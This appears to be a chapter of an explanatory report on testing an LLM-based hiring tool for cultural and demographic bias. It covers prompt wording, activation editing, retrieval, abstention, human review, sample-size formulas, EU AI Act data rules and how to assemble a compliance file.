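Tao and colleagues, who placed OpenAI's models on a map of the world's values, also told each model that it was an average person born and living in a given country. The distance on the map summarises how far the model's answers to ten survey questions are from those of the country's people. For GPT-4o, the average distance across 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the answers moved closer to the local ones in 71% of them. The results for individual places varied enormously:

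| Place | Distance without the country's name | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's ordinary answers were already very close to those of Finns, and naming Finland in the prompt made them less similar, perhaps by moving them towards a stereotype. A company that had tested the prompt only for Jordan would not have discovered this.

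Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with five open-weight models. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five, for example from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3. They also had software repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the version that gave the shortest distances, then tested that version on countries the software had not used. For Llama 4, the average fell from 2.82 with no country named to 2.01 with a handwritten prompt and 0.82 with the best automatic one. For Llama 3.3, the handwritten prompt worked best. Some countries stayed far from their targets whatever the prompt. They also warn that a shorter distance on this map doesn't guarantee suitable behaviour in longer tasks, such as analysing documents.

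The wording matters for newer models too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They measured the gap between models' and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap compared with asking in English without naming a country, so a negative number means that the prompt made it wider:

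| Model | Local language only | "The user is from X" | "Answer as a person from X" | "Predict how a person from X would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The gaps started at 0.31 to 0.37, so even GPT-5.4's best prompt removed only about a fifth of its gap. No prompt could have removed all of the rest, because each model gave one answer per question and a single answer can't match a divided population. The prompts helped most with religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and much less with trust in institutions. With its best prompt, Gemini also avoided about a fifth of the questions.

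Some models hardly react to such instructions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models each answered as 63 personas, 100 times per persona. One of the models chose 7 on a ten-point scale nearly every time, whatever the persona's country. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), earlier studies found that adding demographic descriptions did not make models significantly more representative and could worsen some social biases.

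A country's name is also a vague description of a setting. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) points out that national averages hide regional differences and the views of migrants and minorities. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference in various situations. Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations from their own culture.

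For the hiring tool, "think like a recruiter in Calabria" therefore looks like a poor instruction. Even if it worked, it might reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. The company would do better to find out what the job requires and write that down, for example that a career break to care for a relative shouldn't lower the score.

### Anti-bias instructions and edited activations

In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, prompt instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt also described a real employer. They tried four versions of the instruction, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. For the open model Mistral Small, adding the employer description raised the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates from 2 percentage points to 11.

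The closed models were just as unpredictable. They showed a racial difference of six to nine points when the prompt included Meta's company description and they answered only yes or no. The difference disappeared when they had to give reasons before deciding, but returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. An employer could easily add such a requirement after the software company had finished its tests.

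Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents that attribute. They then adjusted every activation v as follows:

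v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 6 and 2, b is 4. Applicants at 5.5 and 2.3 both move to 4 after the edit, so the rest of the calculation can't use that difference between them.

This reduced the bias to less than 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was a college's name, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The effect on MMLU exam scores varied by model. Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, while the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost 3.7.

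The edit requires access to the model's weights and activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't apply the edit unless the developer offers it as a service. Even with an open model, a company would have to find a new direction for each attribute, such as training in Romania, and check that the edit didn't also remove information about real skills.

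### Retrieval and a choice of models

With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. When an applicant lists "OSS", the hiring tool could look up the official description of that care qualification instead of relying on what the model learned in training. In 2024 Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues found that retrieval improved the accuracy of six language models on medical exam questions by up to 18%. But in the same year Varun Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions.

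The collection used for retrieval has to cover the setting of use. If it describes Italian qualifications but not Romanian ones, retrieval will help applicants trained in Italy and may widen the gap between them and applicants trained in Romania. Retrieval also can't find a rule that nobody has written down.

A system can send different cases to different models. The South Tyrolean warehouse's tool might use one model for Italian applications and another for German ones. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed that a well-chosen combination of models could be up to 4% more accurate than GPT-4 at the same cost. But applicants for the same job compete with one another, so if the model for German applications gives five points more for the same quality, German speakers will rank higher than they should. The company would have to run translated copies of the same applications through both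 models and correct for the difference in scores.

### Narrower use, abstention and human review

If the tool can't score some applicants accurately, the company can exclude them from the tool's intended purpose. In the earlier example, the tool scored 90% of applicants trained in Italy correctly, 80% of those trained elsewhere in the EU and 50% of the rest, for an average of 86.5%. Excluding the last group raises the average to 88.4%, although the model hasn't improved. The excluded applicants now depend on a recruiter to read their applications as promptly as the tool scores the others.

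Abstention applies the same idea to individual cases. The tool estimates its confidence in each score and passes uncertain applications to a recruiter. Suppose it makes 135 errors in 1,000 applications, and the 200 least certain ones contain 70 of them (the 70 is an invented figure). It then makes 65 errors in the remaining 800, so its accuracy rises from 86.5% to 91.9%.

This works only if the model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, which may be true for the majority but not for a small group. For example, the model may be confident but wrong about Romanian nurses. In 2020 Erik Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while it improves average accuracy. The company should recheck accuracy for each group at the chosen confidence level, and count how many people from each group the tool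 refers to a recruiter.

Human review is often the last safeguard, but people tend to follow AI recommendations. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations showed no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

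To make the review more useful, a recruiter could score some applications before seeing the tool's result, and regularly read a random selection of those it ranked low. If 5% of the low-ranked applicants deserved an interview, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The recruiter would still have to recognise that person, which is easier when the tool's score is hidden.

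### Building a local test set

Companies can combine all these remedies, but the remedies may interfere with one another, as the demand for top candidates interfered with the request for reasons. Companies therefore have to test them together, in the system as their customers will use it.

It would first list the relevant features of the applicants it expects, based on its customers' past vacancies. It would then draw applications at random within each important group, because choosing them by hand would probably favour tidy, typical CVs. People who know the local jobs should set the target scores without seeing the tool's score or, where possible, the applicant's name and country of training. Two people should score each application separately. If they agree on only 85% of applications, a tool that matches one of them 95% of the time may have copied that person's habits.

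Keeping the test independent takes some discipline, because the company can't search the developer's training data for copies. It can take several precautions:

- use real applications that nobody has published, preferably written after the model's training ended
- keep one set of applications for improving the prompt and another for the final test
- make sure that the same applicant doesn't appear in both
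- use a contract or a setting that stops the developer from training on the test cases sent through the API

The final test loses its value if the company keeps using it. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts on the same 100 applications and keeps the prompt with the highest score. Some of its advantage will be luck, and it will probably do slightly worse on new applicants. As a further check, the company can change names, dates and employers in the test applications. If accuracy drops even though the qualifications are the same, the model may have been recognising familiar text.

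### How many applications are enough?

For a simple random sample, the margin of error of a measured accuracy p with n applications is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 applications and 90% accuracy, the margin is 5.9 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many applications.

Finding a difference between two groups takes more. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of equally qualified applicants trained in Italy and 15% of those trained abroad. The ratio is 75%, which would break the 80% rule for selection rates. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly:

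n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Here the required sample is about 900 per group. With 100 per group, the company would detect the difference about 15% of the time.

| What the company wants to know | Applications needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of about 90%, to within 6 points | 100 |
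| The same, to within 3 points | 400 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 3,500 |
| Whether shortlisting rates differ, if they are really 42% and 30% | 250 per group |
| The same, if they are really 20% and 15% | 900 per group |
| The same, if they are really 8% and 5% | 1,050 per group |

If only 5% of applicants trained outside the EU, the company would have to review about 18,000 ordinary applications to find 900 of them. A paired test needs far fewer applications because the two copies of each one differ only in the country of training. Suppose 7% of applications make the shortlist only in the Italian version and 2% only in the foreign one. The difference is again five points, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect it. However, the changed detail must be realistic, and the test can't detect bias caused by details the company didn't change.

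Real samples usually contain less information than these formulas assume. Thirty applications for the same vacancy share an advertisement and an employer, so the tool's errors on them may be related. If errors within each vacancy have a correlation of even 0.05, 300 applications from ten such vacancies provide only about as much information as 120 independent ones. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the company checks 20 groups that the tool treats equally, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should check a surprising result on new applications before acting on it.

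### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare results by ethnic origin, religion or disability, the company has to have this information about real applicants. EU data protection law treats it as a special category and forbids its use, with some exceptions. Article 4a of the AI Act allows limited use of it to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, added the article in July 2026. According to its preamble, companies should be able to rely on the article while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

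| Who may rely on it | When |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as the software company | When strictly necessary to meet Article 10's duties to find and correct bias |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as the employer | When strictly necessary to deal with bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination |
| Provider or deployer of any other system or model, such as the model developer | The same as for the deployer |

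All of them must meet six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes. It must control and record who has access, and must not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, and document why it needed them.

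The software company doesn't need this permission to compare results by sex, age or country of training, because none of these is a special category. Ordinary data protection rules still apply. To test whether a Moroccan surname lowers a score, the company can change the surnames on test applications, so it probably couldn't justify collecting applicants' real ethnic origins for that test. It would have a better case for collecting them if it suspected that a combination of schools, addresses and voluntary work put applicants of Moroccan origin at a disadvantage, because changing one detail at a time might miss this.

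The ban on sharing complicates testing for a tool that sends CVs to another company's model. The software company could keep the ethnic data on its own computers and match them with the scores the model returns. Even then, a CV that mentions a mosque may reveal sensitive information to the model's developer. Deleting the data also makes the test harder to repeat, and the company may have to ask new applicants to volunteer the information.

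Nobody has yet explained how strict these conditions are in practice. Davenport said in his June 2025 slides that the standards group was setting aside the earlier version of this permission, partly because it didn't know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the permission to stay narrow, and the final text kept the strict wording.

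### What a local test can't settle

A tool can pass a test without failures and still make serious mistakes in use. If it makes none in 300 random applications, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean up to 500 serious mistakes a year at 50,000 applications. The company would need to test about 1,500 random applications to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 500. It can look for rare faults more efficiently by collecting unusual CVs, but those can't show how common the faults are.

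The results also apply only to the version the company tested. Suppose the developer updates the model, and the tool now gets 12 of the 300 test applications wrong that it previously got right, and nine right that it previously got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, but the results have changed for 21 applications. The company should keep the test set for such comparisons and regularly replace part of it as jobs and applications change. The European Commission notes that a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. A routine model update may or may not count as a substantial modification.

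The company can't tell from a wrong score alone where the fault lies. In the design by Punzi and colleagues, it could manually correct the facts that the tool extracts from a CV, then rerun the later steps. If the score is now right, the fault was in the extraction. If it is still wrong, the cause could be the pretraining data, the developer's later training or the company's own scoring criteria. Changing the criteria can rule them out as the cause, but the company can't tell the other two apart without the developer's help. It can often fix the problem anyway, for instance by sending such cases to a recruiter, but it may be unable to prove that the developer was responsible.

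### A medical product that passed

Medical regulators already clear products built on broad models. In early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared software from Aidoc that flags CT scans with possible rib fractures so radiologists can look at them sooner. The software runs on CARE1, a foundation model that Aidoc trained on medical images and can adapt to many conditions.

US rules for this type of software require the test set to include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases and scans from different kinds of equipment, for the company to estimate the accuracy and margin of error in each. Aidoc's public summaries for its triage products describe tests on scans from several hospitals, with radiologists' readings as the correct answers. The test scans came from different hospitals or dates than the training scans. The usual target was for the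 software to flag at least 80% of the scans that showed the condition and leave at least 80% of the others unflagged.

This is fairly close to the local testing that the hiring tool needs, and it suggests that regulators can judge such a product mainly by its results on a specific task. But the comparison is imperfect, because radiologists can usually agree on whether a rib is broken more easily than recruiters can on who deserves an interview. Aidoc also trained its own model and can inspect the data, whereas the software company rents its model. And tests at several hospitals don't prove that the software works at all others, so a hospital with different scanners or patients would still be wise to check it on its own scans.

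### The hiring tool's compliance file

The software company can now assemble its evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to organise it. The paper separates controls, such as a procedure that lets a person override the system, from tests of how the system behaves. A file with a perfect override procedure but no test results would provide little evidence of whether the scores are right. If the company is small, it can complete its technical documentation using a simplified form that the Commission has to provide.

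Suppose the company limits the tool to applications in Italian for 12 occupations and tests 100 applicants from each of its three groups. It also runs 300 paired applications that differ only in whether the person trained in Italy or Romania. All the results below are invented:

| Part of the file | Evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The same limits in the contract, instructions and sales material | Whether customers respect them |
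| Setting of use | A list of relevant features, with reasons | Whether an authority would add others, such as career breaks |
| Applications used to write the prompt | 150 unpublished applications from all three groups, none used in the final test | Whether the prompt suits employers with unusual requirements |
| Accuracy | 91% for people trained in Italy, 88% elsewhere in the EU, 84% outside it | Whether the seven-point gap is real, since its margin is about nine points |
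| Equal treatment | 20% shortlisted with Italian training, 19% with Romanian training | Bias by ethnic origin, and against people trained in other countries |
| Pretraining data | The developer's public summary and its answers under the written agreement | Whether the data are sufficiently representative of hiring in Italy |
| Human review | Recruiters can override any score and read 50 random low-ranked applications a month | Whether they notice the tool's mistakes |
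| Updates | A fixed model version, and the same tests before any change | How long the developer will keep that version available |

The paired result is the most reassuring. Its margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the true difference is unlikely to be more than 3.5 points, which would still satisfy the 80% rule at this shortlisting rate. The accuracy results are weaker evidence. The weighted average is 90.2%, but the company can't yet tell whether the tool is worse for people trained outside the EU or whether the 100 sampled were unusually hard to score.

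The pretraining data are the largest legal gap. If Article 10 covers them, the company needs either more information from the developer or an authority that accepts good results as evidence that the data were good enough. Testing another thousand applications would strengthen the evidence from results but wouldn't reveal what the data contain.

The company can deal with some of the other gaps before launch. Suppose only eight of the 100 people trained outside the EU are nurses, and the tool scores six of them correctly. Its true accuracy for such nurses could be from about 35% to 97%. The company could exclude these nurses from the tool's intended purpose and have employers send their applications straight to a recruiter. It could then collect another hundred or so of these applications, with the applicants' permission, before it lets the tool score this group.
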